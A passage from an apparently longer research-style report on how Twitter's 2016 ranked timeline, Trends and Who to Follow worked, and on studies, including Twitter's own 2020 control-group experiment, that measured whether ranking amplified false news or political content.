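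Twitter's ranking could also have affected how false stories spread. As with Grinberg and colleagues' sharing rates, the number of retweets depends on both how many people see a story and how many of them choose to share it. If the software showed false stories to 30% more people, and those people were 31% more likely to retweet them, the overall retweet rate would be about 70% higher (1.3 × 1.31 ≈ 1.7). Human choice alone could produce the same 70% increase and the same retweet data.

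Li and Gao (2026), in *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?*, object that observed sharing may reflect a platform's ranking as well as human choice. Some of their evidence comes from posts about the 2024 election on X, as Twitter is now called. Among tweets with the same total engagement, replies made up 33% of reactions to those linking to low-credibility sites and 46% of reactions to those linking to high-credibility sites. Low-credibility tweets thus relied more on quick reactions such as likes and retweets, though they did not necessarily get more engagement overall. But X's ranking had already influenced who saw the tweets, so even this difference may not reflect human choice alone.

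*Measuring the co-evolution of online engagement with (mis)information and its visibility* (2025) models sharing and visibility together, using changes in follower counts. Like potential exposures, follower counts do not reflect where a post appears in the feed.

Ranking also makes retweet cascades harder to reconstruct. In a chronological feed, where the newest post is at the top, it makes sense to assume that someone retweeted the most recent poster among the accounts they follow. In a ranked feed, the person may have seen an older post first, or a recommended one from an account they didn't follow.

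### Before the ranked feed

Twitter introduced the ranked feed in February 2016, about ten years into the period that Vosoughi and colleagues studied. If most of their retweet cascades started before then, ranking cannot explain most of the gap between how true and false stories spread. But the number of false rumors reached one of its peaks at the end of 2016, and their main article does not report separate results for the years before and after the change.

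The students' sample came entirely from 2016 and gave nearly the same results as the full data. If ranking had strongly favored false stories, the gap should have been wider in that sample. The comparison is rough, since the two samples contained different rumors and the full data also include 2016.

People probably already retweeted false rumors more often than true ones when feeds were chronological. Vosoughi and colleagues have made their data available to other researchers, who could test this directly by comparing only the true and false cascades from before February 2016.

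## How Twitter ranked and recommended posts in 2016

By the party conventions of July 2016, Twitter's software ranked a small part of nearly every user's feed. When users came back after an hour or more, they saw about a dozen tweets chosen for them at the top, with the rest of the feed still in chronological order below. Twitter also ran two other recommenders: Trends, which listed suddenly popular topics, and Who to Follow, which suggested accounts.

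### From an option to the default

In January 2015, a year before it changed the feed itself, Twitter added a box called "While you were away" that showed users tweets they had probably missed. The box held five tweets, according to Phone Scoop's *Twitter Tweaks Timelines Yet Again*. A product manager said the choice of tweets depended on "engagement and other factors", according to *Twitter to update users 'while you were away'* (2015). People who looked in occasionally saw the box more often than people who were on Twitter all day.

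In early February 2016, BuzzFeed reported that Twitter would introduce an "algorithmic timeline". Users protested under the hashtag #RIPTwitter, and chief executive Jack Dorsey had to promise that the chronological timeline would stay. On 10 February, Twitter released the ranked feed as an optional setting, "Show me the best Tweets first". Chapman (2016) pointed out in *Twitter lets hot tweets rise to top of timelines* that the company's announcement did not explain what made a tweet one of the best.

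The option became the default about five weeks later. The Next Web's *Twitter is now turning on its new algorithmic timeline for everyone* (2016) dates the first reports of the change to 15 March and says some users got a notification while others noticed nothing. Twitter told Marketing Land that the share of users opting out was "in the low single digits" (*Twitter's algorithmic timeline now fully rolled out, few opt-outs reported*). A year later, Slate's *Twitter's New Order* reported that it was under 2%.

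Such low numbers are poor evidence that people liked the change, since many didn't know about it. But with numbers this low, almost everyone in the studies of autumn 2016 had a ranked feed, apart from a randomly chosen group that Twitter kept on the old feed for comparison.

The collection dates also limit what those studies can show about ranking. Neither Bovet and Makse nor Grinberg and colleagues collected tweets from before the change. Budak's sample covers the periods before and after it, but the presidential primaries were under way in March 2016, so a jump in fake news that month could have come from the primaries or the ranking change.

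### How much of the feed was ranked

The ranked section had no fixed length. In an interview for Pierce (2016), *What you need to know about Twitter’s algorithmic timeline*, Twitter product manager Michelle Haq said it averaged about a dozen tweets and might appear more often for someone who followed 1,000 accounts than for someone who followed 20.

The fullest description of the feed in its first year comes from Slate's interview with Deepak Rao, who managed the home timeline. After an hour or two away, a user would see tweets the software had picked at the top, arranged newest first so that they looked like an ordinary feed. The top one might be 10 or 15 minutes old, and one a little lower more than an hour old. The usual feed followed, starting with the newest tweet. Refreshing the page pushed the picks out of view.

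People who had been away for several hours or days might also see a box called "In case you missed it", formerly "While you were away". Twitter ordered tweets by score only in that box.

Suppose 2,000 tweets arrive overnight for the user in the earlier example, who follows 500 accounts and reads 50 tweets per visit. The software picks 12 of them, and the user then reads the 38 newest. If the user doesn't open Twitter again that day, about a quarter of the day's reading is ranked. With four more visits of 50 tweets, each after a short break, the ranked share falls to about 5%.

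Ranking therefore mattered most for occasional users. It may have mattered more than these percentages indicate, because people are more likely to read the top of a feed than the bottom. Still, posting time determined most of what heavy users scrolled through in 2016.

Twitter also put a few tweets from accounts the user did not follow into the home timeline. It began trying this in October 2014, according to *More Accounts, Fewer Links* (Bandy and Diakopoulos, 2021), and Slate still described it as an experiment in 2017.

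### How the software scored a tweet

Twitter described the procedure in an engineering post in May 2017. Each time a user opened or refreshed the home timeline, the software did the following:

1. It collected every tweet from the accounts the user followed since the last visit.
2. It predicted how likely this particular user was to react to each one.
3. It gave each tweet a relevance score based on those predictions.
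4. It put a set of the highest-scoring tweets at the top, newest first, and the remainder underneath.

The predictions drew on thousands of signals, and Twitter named a few of them to Slate. Some concerned the tweet: its age, whether it included a link, picture or video, how many people had retweeted, liked or clicked on it, and how that compared with the author's other tweets. Others concerned the user's history with the author, such as how often the user reacted to the author's tweets and how long the user spent reading them. None of the signals Twitter named measured whether a story was true or its source reliable.

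The software of 2016 was simpler than what followed. According to Zhuang, Thiagarajan and Sweeney (2019), in *Ranking Tweets with TensorFlow*, the first models used logistic regression and shallow decision trees. Logistic regression adds up the signals, each multiplied by a number that the software has learned from past reactions, and converts the total z into a probability:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

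Suppose z starts at −4 for an average tweet, which gives a 1.8% chance that the user will retweet it. If the user has often retweeted this author, the software might add 2, raising the chance to 12%. A picture might add another 0.5, raising it to 18%.

A sum like this treats each signal separately. To account for a user who retweets pictures only from friends, an engineer has to think of that combination and add it by hand. Zhuang and colleagues explain that this became unworkable as the number of signals grew, and that in 2017 Twitter switched to deep learning, which finds the combinations itself. Because the switch came after the election, descriptions of Twitter's ranking as a powerful neural network don't apply to the campaign.

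Twitter tested each new version by showing it to some users and comparing their behavior with that of other users. The engineering post mentions engagements per user and time spent on Twitter as typical measures. Rao told Slate that his team ran dozens of these experiments a month, and that "every possible engagement and attention metric went up" when the ranked feed arrived. The company would not say how large the increase was. The 2017 post mentions only how interesting and engaging a tweet would be, but by 2019 Twitter's definition of relevance also included how likely a tweet was to encourage healthy public conversation, according to Zhuang and colleagues.

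### Combining the predictions

A tweet can provoke several reactions, and the software needs one number to sort by. The formula that Twitter published in 2023 multiplies the predicted probability of each reaction by a weight and adds up the results:

score = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + w₃p₃ + …

Here p is the probability that the user will take a given action, such as replying to the tweet, and w is the value the company puts on that action. The 2023 weights included 13.5 for a reply, 1.0 for a retweet and 0.5 for a like. Twitter never published the weights it used in 2016, and it may not have combined its predictions this way from the start.

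Two hypothetical tweets competing for the top of one user's feed illustrate how the formula works. Tweet A links to a fabricated story about ballot boxes, and Tweet B is a friend's question about which polling place to use.

| Reaction | Weight | Chance for A | Adds to A's score | Chance for B | Adds to B's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 10% | 0.050 | 4% | 0.020 |
| Retweet | 1.0 | 8% | 0.080 | 1% | 0.010 |
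| Reply | 13.5 | 1% | 0.135 | 2.5% | 0.338 |
| Score | | | 0.265 | | 0.368 |

The user is far more likely to like or retweet the false story, but the friend's question scores higher because the user is more likely to reply to it. Li and Gao report that X cut the weight of a reply to 5.0 in August 2026. With that weight and the other two unchanged, the false story scores 0.180 and the friend's question 0.155. The same predictions can put either tweet first depending on the weights, so nobody can use the 2023 weights to work out what a feed looked like in 2016.

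The formula also counts a reply that debunks a story the same as one that supports it. If the ballot story made people angry enough to argue with it, raising the chance of a reply to 3%, its score under the 2023 weights would be 0.535, well above that of the friend's question.

The weights apply to the predicted probabilities of one user's reactions, not to the number of replies a tweet has already received. The common reading that one reply is worth 27 likes is therefore wrong. Replies are rare, so their probabilities are small and need a large weight to make any difference. According to Twitter's documentation, which *Engagement Weight Calculator* quotes, the company first chose the weights so that each reaction would contribute about equally on average. It later changed them to "optimize for platform metrics".

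### What the published code adds

Twitter released much of its ranking code on 31 March 2023, a few months after Elon Musk bought the company. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist writing for the Knight First Amendment Institute, called the ranking formula the most important part of the release and noted that no major social media company had published one before. The formula wasn't in the code itself because Twitter adjusted the weights so often that it stored them separately. Twitter changed the published version soon after the release.

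The code was not enough to explain why a particular user saw a particular tweet, because the company had left out the trained models that make the predictions and the data on users' behavior used to train them. Narayanan accepted that publishing these would violate users' privacy. He also warned against reading too much into the scores. The code multiplied paying subscribers' scores by two to four, but that did not mean two to four times as many people saw their tweets, since reach depends on how users react and how the software responds to those reactions.

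In January 2026, X published new code for its main feed, according to PPC Land (2026). Li and Gao found that this code still added up weighted predictions, although a newer model made them. In August, X released a version that was 10 to 15 times larger and included the weights. An X executive said outsiders could now run the ranker themselves, according to a TechCrunch report quoted in Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*.

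Bekavac and Mayer (2026) examined an earlier update, from 2025. They traced the finished feed back through about 615,000 lines of code and found 13 places where the live system depended on a model, list or setting that X had not released. The parts that rank and filter posts were among the hardest to inspect. The August release may have filled some of these gaps.

For studying the 2016 election, the published code is useful mainly as an example of how a company uses predicted reactions to rank tweets. The 2023 system ranked the whole feed, drawing on about 1,500 candidate tweets, roughly half of them from accounts the user did not follow. The 2016 system chose a dozen tweets from accounts the user followed. Simulations that use the published formula therefore model a much more powerful system than the one voters had.

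### Constant posting and strong reactions

A chronological feed favors accounts that post constantly. Every tweet, however dull, appears at the top when it is posted, so an account that tweets 100 times a day appears there 50 times as often as one that tweets twice. The supersharers in Grinberg and colleagues' panel tweeted a median of 71 times a day. An account tweeting at that rate would supply 3.6% of the tweets in a feed that receives 2,000 a day.

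A ranked feed gives more prominence to posts that draw reactions. If the software picked its dozen tweets at random from those 2,000, the supersharer would get 3.6% of the places on average, or less than half a tweet. Ranking increases that share only if the account's tweets score higher than the others in that follower's feed, and reduces it if they score lower.

The supersharers' tweets probably scored lower. Many only repeated an article's headline, and if few people reacted to these, the software would have ranked a friend's joke or a famous person's announcement above them.

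Twitter's software scored each tweet separately for each user, and past interaction with an author was one of the signals. A follower who retweeted a supersharer every day would therefore have seen more of that account's tweets than a follower who ignored them. Ranking could have concentrated fake news among the people who already liked it, while reducing it for everyone else.

An account that posts constantly also has more chances to get one tweet into the top dozen. X now limits this. In its August 2026 code, a second post by the same author keeps 62.5% of its score, a third keeps about 44%, and no post keeps less than 25%, according to JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, an AI-assisted reading of the code. Twitter's early limits seem to have been weaker. Slate reported in 2017 that engineers were still struggling to keep the same people's tweets from appearing every time a user opened the app.

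Bandy and Diakopoulos compared Twitter's ranked and chronological feeds in early 2020. They set up eight test accounts that followed the same accounts as eight real users, chosen to represent different communities on Twitter. They collected both feeds from each test account twice a day for a month. The ten accounts that appeared most often filled 45% of the average chronological feed but 21% of the ranked one, and the ranked feed contained more than twice as many different accounts.

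This supports the idea that ranking works against accounts that post very often. The exact percentages are uncertain because they come from only eight test accounts. By 2020, Twitter also ranked much more of the feed than in 2016 and added many tweets from accounts users didn't follow. Some of the extra variety came from the added tweets.

They also found that 51% of tweets in the chronological feeds linked to a page outside Twitter, compared with less than 20% in the ranked feeds. If ranking had a similar effect in 2016, people would have seen fewer links to both fake and real news sites than counts of potential exposures suggest. The tweets that replaced them could still have been false. Tyler's voting machine video had no link to a fake news site, and its nearly 30,000 retweets would have counted strongly in its favor.

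One of the signals might have helped little-known accounts too. Because the software compared a tweet's engagement with that of the author's other tweets, an ordinary user's sudden success would have stood out more than a celebrity's. The man in Austin who tweeted about the coaches had about 40 followers, so 20 retweets would have been exceptional for him. The same signal could have made it easier to promote a tweet with bots, if Twitter didn't discount their engagement.

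Slate's writer thought Trump had almost certainly gained from the ranked feed, since his tweets got tens of thousands of retweets and would regularly have topped his followers' timelines. By the same reasoning, Clinton, CNN and anyone else with a large and enthusiastic audience would also have gained. The writer also noticed that tweets from the conservatives he followed, whom he read but rarely reacted to, almost never appeared among the tweets recommended to him. That observation comes from one person's feed, and Twitter released no data on it or on Trump's gain.

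### Trends

Trends appeared separately from the home timeline, as a short list of hashtags and phrases. Clicking on a trend showed tweets about it from anyone on Twitter, so a topic on the list could reach people who followed none of the accounts discussing it. By default, Twitter adjusted the list to each user's location and the accounts they followed.

Twitter's trending list favored sudden increases over sheer volume. A hashtag that went from 50 tweets an hour to 3,000 was much more likely to trend than a topic that went from 20,000 to 21,000. This kept permanent topics such as the weather from filling the list, but it also gave organized groups an opening. A few thousand tweets that would go unnoticed in the general conversation about an election might be enough to get a new hashtag onto the list if they were all posted in the same hour.

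Bandy and Diakopoulos cite a 2010 study in which over 85% of trending topics had to do with the news. Someone who saw a hashtag on the trending list could easily have taken it for news.

The best-known evidence of attempts to push hashtags in 2016 comes from Twitter's testimony to Congress. Its acting general counsel, Sean Edgett, told a Senate subcommittee in October 2017 that in the two months before the election, Twitter's systems for detecting automation had hidden about a quarter of the tweets with #PodestaEmails and 48% of those with #DNCLeak from search. The hashtags referred to emails stolen from Clinton's campaign chairman and the Democratic Party, respectively.

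These percentages count tweets that Twitter's systems flagged as automated or spam, which may have included some from real enthusiasts. They do not measure how often the hashtags reached the Trends list or whether they would have done so without the automation. The hashtags were also not false stories, since the emails were largely genuine. The percentages suggest that people were using automation to make political topics look more popular on Twitter in 2016, and that the company was catching a good deal of it.

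### Who to Follow

Who to Follow, which suggested accounts, changed what users saw more slowly than ranking or Trends did. Each time a user accepted a suggestion, the home timeline gained all of that account's future tweets and retweets. In 2016 this largely determined what the ranking software could choose from, because nearly all the candidates came from followed accounts.

In 2013, Twitter's engineers described how the company suggested accounts to follow. The software took many short random walks through the network, starting from the user and moving from each account to one that account followed. The accounts it reached most often became the user's "circle of trust". It then suggested the accounts most followed by members of that circle. If Ann follows Bob and Carol, and both of them follow a gardening writer whom Ann doesn't, the writer is a likely suggestion.

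Su, Sharma and Goel (2016), in *The Effect of Recommendations on Network Structure*, compared how fast accounts of different sizes gained followers before and after Twitter introduced its "Who to Follow" recommendations in mid-2010. Accounts of every size gained followers faster afterward, but the most popular ones benefited substantially more than average.

They traced this to three causes. First, suggestions based on friends of friends favor popular accounts in proportion to their following. An account with 10,000 followers is on about ten times as many paths through the network as one with 1,000, so the software suggests it about ten times as often. Second, without the feature, the larger account would still have gained followers faster than the smaller one, but less than ten times as fast. Third, users were more likely to accept a suggestion if the account was already popular, perhaps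 because they recognized the name.

Twitter's unintentional 2010 experiment is good evidence about the feature at its launch because the change was abrupt. But Twitter had rebuilt the system by 2016, and the study did not examine political accounts or sources of false news. If the pattern held, the feature probably helped already famous accounts most during the campaign, such as those of CNN, *The New York Times* and Trump.

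Accounts in the middle, such as @TEN_GOP, could have benefited as well. The conservatives who retweeted it presumably followed similar accounts, so a method based on shared connections would have tended to suggest it to other conservatives. No known study has measured how many of the Internet Research Agency's followers came from Who to Follow. Twitter's records of which suggestions users accepted could show this, but the company has not published them.

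## Twitter's own test of whether ranking favoured political content

In 2020, politicians' tweets reached more people in Twitter's ranked feed than in a chronological one, and in six of seven countries the mainstream right gained more than the mainstream left. Twitter's researchers found this using an experiment the company had been running since June 2016. Their study is the best available measurement of how ranking affected the reach of political tweets, but the tweets were posted almost four years after the election, and the researchers did not look at false news separately.

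### The accounts that kept the old feed

When Twitter introduced the ranked feed, it kept a random 1% of accounts worldwide on the chronological feed. Its engineers used this control group to judge and improve the ranking. Huszár, Ktena and colleagues used the same group to study the amplification of political content in *Algorithmic amplification of politics on Twitter* (2022). Five of the six researchers had been Twitter employees, and the sixth was a paid consultant.

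Twitter compared the control group with a treatment group, a random 4% of accounts, which had the ranked feed like almost everyone else. In June 2020 there were 11,617,373 control accounts and 46,470,596 treatment accounts. Many were dormant, and only about 12% of the accounts in the experiment logged in on a given day.

Random assignment matters because people who choose to turn ranking off are probably unusual. A journalist following breaking news, for example, might prefer to see the newest tweets first and also follow far more politicians than most people do. Treatment users could switch to the newest tweets on their phones, but Huszár and colleagues still counted those who did as treatment users. This preserved the random assignment, though it made the two groups a little more alike and the measured effects a little smaller.

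Only the home timeline was different for the control group. Its members still had algorithmic features such as Trends, personalized search results, Who to Follow and notifications. The ranked timeline often showed tweets from accounts the user did not follow because someone the user did follow had liked them. A chronological timeline showed such a tweet only if a followed account retweeted it.

### The amplification ratio

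Twitter's app recorded that a user had seen a tweet if at least half of it was on the screen for at least half a second. This is much better evidence of what people saw than the potential exposures in Grinberg and colleagues' study, which include tweets that never appeared on anyone's screen. But someone can scroll past a tweet in that time without reading it.

The reach of a set of tweets is the number of people who saw at least one of them that day. If T is the reach in the treatment group and C the reach in the control group, the amplification ratio is:

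a = [(T + 1) / (4C + 1) − 1] × 100%

The 4 accounts for the treatment group being four times as large as the control group, and adding one to the top and bottom prevents division by zero. Suppose 1,000 control users in Canada see at least one tweet by a Conservative member of parliament one day. If 4,000 treatment users do, the ratio is 0%, meaning ranking made no difference. If 8,000 do, the ratio is about 100%, meaning ranking doubled the reach. If 3,000 do, it is about −25%.

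The ratio counts people, not views. If the ranked feed showed the same number of people ten Conservative tweets each instead of one, the ratio would still be 0%. *Auditing the audits* (Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, 2024) therefore proposes a second measure that counts every view. The difference matters for fake news because most of it appeared in a few people's feeds, and ranking could have shown those people much more of it without reaching anyone new.

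### Politicians in seven countries

Huszár and colleagues identified 3,634 Twitter accounts belonging to members of national legislatures and analyzed their tweets from 1 April to 15 August 2020. They included replies and retweets with an added comment, but left out plain retweets because several politicians might have retweeted the same post. They counted only viewers in the politician's own country, then compared the largest mainstream parties of the left and right.

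| Country | Left | Right | Which gained more from ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | Liberals (43%) | Conservatives (167%) | Right |
| United Kingdom | Labour (112%) | Conservatives (176%) | Right |
| United States | Democrats | Republicans | Right |
| France | Socialists | Republicans | Right |
| Spain | Socialist Workers' Party | People's Party | Right |
| Japan | Constitutional Democrats | Liberal Democrats | Right |
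| Germany | Social Democrats | Christian Democrats and Christian Social Union | No significant difference |

All the major parties gained reach from ranking, some by more than 200%. The gaps between left and right were largest in Canada and the United Kingdom. The Republicans' advantage in the United States was smaller but still statistically significant. The American figures cover only the House of Representatives and the Senate, and the study did not include President Trump's account.

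Ministers, including the prime minister, sit in parliament in Canada and Britain and their tweets attract unusual attention, but the results were similar when leading figures from both government and opposition were left out. Ranking also did not consistently favor the party in power. The Conservatives gained more than their main rivals both in Canada, where they were in opposition, and in Britain, where they were in government.

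Far-left and far-right parties generally gained less from ranking than moderate parties in the same country. The far-left and far-right parties included Vox in Spain, Alternative for Germany and the Left in Germany, and National Rally and France Unbowed in France. This is evidence against the common belief that ranking by engagement pushes people toward extremes, but it applies only to elected politicians, and most extreme posts come from other people. The result includes no American politicians because Congress had no comparable party.

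### Why a party can gain when its typical member does not

The researchers also calculated a ratio for each politician separately. Some gained as much as 400%, while others reached fewer people in the ranked feed than in the chronological one. In the United States, the United Kingdom and Canada, they found no significant relationship between a politician's party and the size of the gain.

This is consistent with the result for parties because politicians' audiences can overlap more in one group than in the other. Suppose for simplicity that the control and treatment groups are the same size, and that two senators from one party each reach 100 people in each group. Both senators have a ratio of 0%. If they reach the same 100 people in the control group but different people in the treatment group, the party reaches 100 control users and 200 treatment users, so its ratio is 100%.

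The party and individual results can also differ because some members have much larger audiences than others. A party's reach depends heavily on its most widely seen members, while the comparison of individuals gives every member equal weight. If ranking tripled the reach of five famous senators and left that of their 45 colleagues unchanged, the party could gain a lot while its typical senator gained nothing. The researchers recalculated the party figures many times with random selections of members to allow for this.

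BetaNews' *Twitter's algorithms actually promote right-wing ideologies, not liberal ones* (2021) reproduces Twitter's summary of the findings, in which the company says the individual differences arose because its software did not use party or ideology. That explains why two Republicans could get different results, but it does not rule out a bias between parties, because the software did use a user's past reactions to authors, which often follow party lines.

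### News from the left, right and center

Huszár and colleagues studied links to American news outlets, regardless of who tweeted them. They used ratings of the outlets' political bias from the organization AllSides and excluded nonpolitical articles such as recipes and sports. This left about 100 million tweets linking to 6.2 million articles. Most of the paper dates the tweets to April through August 2020, but its methods section gives March through June.

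Under AllSides' ratings, ranking increased the reach of links to outlets on the left by 12%. Outlets on the right gained marginally more, and those in the center gained less than either. After other teams at Twitter questioned whether AllSides alone was reliable, the researchers repeated the analysis with ratings from Ad Fontes Media. Outlets on the left then gained 10.5%, clearly less than any other category. The other categories had similar gains, although the gain for neutral outlets was somewhat smaller.

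The two sets of ratings mostly match for outlets on the right but not for those on the left. AllSides, for example, rates the news pages of *The New York Times* as leaning left, while Ad Fontes rates them as neutral. The right's advantage over the left in news was therefore small under one set of ratings and larger under the other.

The study found that Twitter's ranking amplified partisan news outlets more than those in the center, but did not amplify far-left and far-right political parties significantly more than moderate ones. The Conversation mistakenly reported the finding about parties as a finding about news outlets.

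A ratio based on reach has a ceiling. If 80% of the control users who open Twitter on a given day see at least one link to a left-leaning outlet, ranking can raise that to at most 100%, a gain of 25%. Few users see a tweet by a particular party's politicians on any day, so that share has far more room to grow. The ratios therefore don't show that ranking helped politicians about ten times as much as it helped news.

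The right-wing category included some sites that Grinberg and colleagues had classified as fake news sources, such as Gateway Pundit and the Daily Caller, alongside the *New York Post*, *National Review* and Fox News's opinion pages. Breitbart gained less than its category as a whole and the *New York Post* gained more, so the figure for Gateway Pundit could be far from the figure for the category. The researchers offered to share daily audience counts for the 150 largest outlets, which would let others calculate the ratio for any fake news site among them.

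### Ranking affected the control group too

An ordinary experiment assumes that treating one person does not affect another, and its results are hard to interpret when this is not true. Twitter's experiment could not avoid this interference. About 99% of accounts were outside the control group, so control users' feeds mostly contained tweets and retweets by people whose own feeds were ranked.

Huszár and colleagues expected interference between the two groups to make their amplification figures too low. For example, if a tweet would reach 1,000 people in each of two equal groups without ranking, and ranking doubled its reach in the treatment group to 2,000, some of the extra viewers would retweet it to people in the control group. If this raised its reach there to 1,500, the measured amplification would be 33% instead of the true 100%. They did not try to correct for this because no available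 method would have guaranteed an unbiased answer.

Interference could also distort the comparison between left and right. If ranking doubled the reach of both parties' tweets from 1,000 to 2,000, but the left's supporters retweeted more, the left's reach in the control group might rise to 1,500 and the right's to only 1,200. The measured amplification would then be 33% for the left and 67% for the right. There is no evidence that this happened, but the experiment cannot rule it out.

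The chronological feed is also a questionable baseline because it depends on whom people follow, and years of recommendations had influenced that. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *The Myth of the Algorithm* (2023), Lum and Lazovich call the study the best measurement of amplification on a real platform, but demonstrate this weakness with a simulation. It had 100 identical accounts, some of which the software favored. In each round, every account had a 5% chance of following each account the software showed it.

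After 50 rounds, the favoured accounts had so many extra followers that they also dominated the chronological feed, and the comparison found no amplification, however strong the favouritism. When the first 50 rounds were fair, the same comparison showed that strongly favoured accounts got about four times as many views. Real people do not follow accounts at random, so the simulation shows that the comparison can miss amplification, but not how much it would miss on Twitter. It would have missed less in autumn 2016, when the ranked feed was only months old, although Who to Follow had been influencing whom people followed since 2010.

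Ranking may also have kept people on Twitter longer, as the company's own tests suggested when it introduced the ranked feed. If treatment users scrolled further in 2020, they would have seen more tweets of every kind, and all parties would have gained even if the software did not favour politics. That could explain some of the general increase, but it explains less well why the right gained more than the left.

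### Why did the right gain more?

The experiment did not establish why ranking amplified some parties more than others. Huszár and colleagues suggest that parties' different strategies on Twitter might explain the gap, but leave the cause to later research. When Twitter announced the results in October 2021, it also said that finding the cause would need further analysis. It said that amplification was a problem if it came from "preferential treatment as a function of how the algorithm is constructed" rather than from how people used the platform.

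Rumman Chowdhury, who led Twitter's work on machine learning ethics, thought users might be part of the cause. "We can't model for how individuals or groups of people will use Twitter", she said, as quoted in Gizmodo's *Twitter Doesn't Know Why Its Algorithms Amplify Right-Leaning Political Content*. Her colleague Jutta Williams said in Platformer's *How Twitter got research right* that the way Twitter weighted its recommendations might have contributed, but that the company had not intended any political effect. Platformer also suggested that right-wing politicians might tweet in ways that attract more comments, which leads the software to promote their tweets.

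NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics' *Twitter Amplifies Conservative Politicians. Is it Because Users Mock Them?* (2021) develops that idea with data on members of Congress. Twitter users say a tweet has been "ratioed" when it gets more replies and quotes than retweets, which usually means that people dislike it. The center's researchers scored each tweet this way:

(quotes + replies − retweets) / (quotes + replies + retweets)

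A tweet with 40 replies, 20 quotes and 20 retweets would score 0.5. The two members with the highest typical scores in 2021 were Democrats, Kyrsten Sinema and Joe Manchin, who had often blocked their own party's plans. The next 18 were Republicans. Software that counts a hostile reply as engagement could therefore have given Republicans more prominence. The researchers said their data did not prove this, and they did not study the other six countries.

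Bouchaud and Ramaciotti simulated feeds for 6,363 French Twitter users, using software trained on likes and retweets that volunteers had recorded through a browser add-on. As in Twitter's study, the right gained more across all users. When they separated users by political leaning, ranking mainly showed people more of the politicians they already agreed with. These results offer an explanation for the right's advantage that does not depend on mockery. The software did not predict replies, so hostile replies could not have produced the advantage in this simulation.

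Such a preference for agreeable politicians can produce a gap between parties even if the software treats both sides alike. Suppose there are 1,000 left-wing and 1,000 right-wing users, and each sees only politicians from their own side. In chronological feeds, 500 left-wing users and 300 right-wing users see a politician on a given day. If ranking raises both numbers to 600, the audience for left-wing politicians grows by 20% and the audience for right-wing politicians grows by 100%.

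In *Crowdsourced audit of Twitter's recommender systems*, Bouchaud, Chavalarias and Panahi (2023) found that, for 51 far-left volunteers, Twitter's ranking made tweets from the far-left accounts they followed about 22% more visible. It seemed to make right-leaning accounts less visible, but that estimate was too uncertain to rule out no effect. The groups of volunteers were small and self-selected.

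People's sharing could also have contributed. The Annenberg School for Communication's *Twitter Gives Conservative News Greater Visibility Than Liberal Content* describes research on the protests of summer 2020, which overlapped with Twitter's study. The news that people shared most often leaned right, even though earlier work had found that Twitter users tended to be liberal. But the people sharing it had ranked feeds, so their sharing is not independent evidence about the cause.

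### What the experiment implies about autumn 2016

Ranking can greatly change how many people see political tweets, and given the 2020 results, it is hard to assume that ranking had no effect in 2016. The effect was probably smaller than in 2020, though, because Twitter's software ranked much less of the feed in 2016.

The study by Huszár and colleagues is weaker evidence about which side ranking favoured in 2016 than about whether ranking had an effect at all. *Liberals and conservatives share information differently on social media* (2025) notes that the 2016 algorithm could have been substantially different from the one they measured. The politicians and their followers had also changed by 2020. Neither Trump nor Clinton was a member of Congress in 2016 or 2020, so the Republican advantage in Congress does not settle whether ranking helped Trump's own tweets, as Slate's writer suspected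 it did.

Although most fake news sites in 2016 supported Trump, an algorithm that favored the right did not necessarily favor fake news. In 2020 the right's advantage in news was marginal by one set of ratings, and Breitbart gained less from ranking than other right-wing outlets. A false story might also have drawn more or fewer reactions than an accurate one from an equally conservative site, but the study did not compare them.

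In late 2019 the researchers wrote down hypotheses about abusive posts, political polarization and misinformation, but in June 2020 they prioritized politics because better outside data were available. Twitter's control group had existed since before the party conventions of July 2016. If the company kept records of which tweets appeared on users' screens that autumn, it could have calculated the amplification ratio for links to Gateway Pundit or Infowars during the campaign. It has not published such a calculation.

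## Whether ranking favours unreliable news sources

During the 2022 midterm elections, Twitter's ranked feed showed test accounts far fewer links to unreliable news sites than the chronological feed did. But it showed them fewer links of every kind, and for most of the accounts, the links it did show were more likely to lead to an unreliable site. Studies that measured views, rumors or anger instead of links are less favorable to ranking. All of this evidence comes from 2020 or later, most of it from after Elon Musk bought Twitter in October 2022.

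### Fewer links, but a larger share from unreliable sites

In *The Role of Follow Networks and Twitter's Content Recommender on Partisan Skew*, Duskin, Schafer and colleagues (2026) created 20 automated accounts for the midterms. Each began by following one candidate in a close Senate race, half of them Democrats and half Republicans. From September 2022, each account followed about a dozen more people a day. Half the accounts took Twitter's suggestions, and the other half picked people retweeted by accounts they already followed. Twitter restricted two accounts. Of the remaining 18, five ended up following mostly left-leaning accounts, five mostly right-leaning ones and eight a mixture.

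Twice a day from 2 to 25 November, the researchers saved the first 50 tweets in each account's ranked and chronological feeds. They checked the links against the Iffy Index, a list of sites with poor credibility ratings. The percentages below are averages across accounts, so they differ slightly from percentages calculated from the counts.

| Accounts followed | Feed | Tweets | Links | Links to unreliable sites | Share of tweets | Share of links |
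|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly left | Chronological | 12,491 | 2,412 | 89 | 0.7% | 3.8% |
| Mostly left | Ranked | 13,120 | 157 | 14 | 0.1% | 9.0% |
| Mixed | Chronological | 19,812 | 4,708 | 496 | 2.5% | 11.0% |
| Mixed | Ranked | 20,263 | 1,237 | 250 | 1.3% | 20.0% |
| Mostly right | Chronological | 12,283 | 2,394 | 708 | 5.8% | 31.5% |
| Mostly right | Ranked | 12,575 | 270 | 84 | 0.7% | 29.3% |

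In the ranked feed, links to unreliable sites fell as a share of tweets for every group, and by almost nine tenths for the right-leaning accounts. As a share of links, they roughly doubled for the left-leaning and mixed accounts and did not change significantly for the right-leaning ones. Across all 18 accounts, the ranked feed had 83% fewer links but only 73% fewer links to unreliable sites. The share of links is the better measure of whether the software preferred some sites to others, but the share of tweets better reflects how much unreliable news a person saw. The 9.0% for the left-leaning accounts is based on only 14 links.

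The choice of measure explains some of the disagreement between studies. Duskin and colleagues cite a three-week experiment, published by Wang and others in 2024, in which the ranked feed showed people less news but from slightly more trustworthy sources. They point out that the experiment did not adjust for the drop in links. The samples also differed, because Wang's participants were real users whose past likes and retweets the software could learn from, whereas the test accounts never reacted to a tweet. In a 2021 paper, Bandy and Diakopoulos reported that major news brands and junk news sites both had a larger share of exposure in the ranked feed, even though it contained less news overall. Their results may reflect an earlier version of the software.

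### Rumors without links

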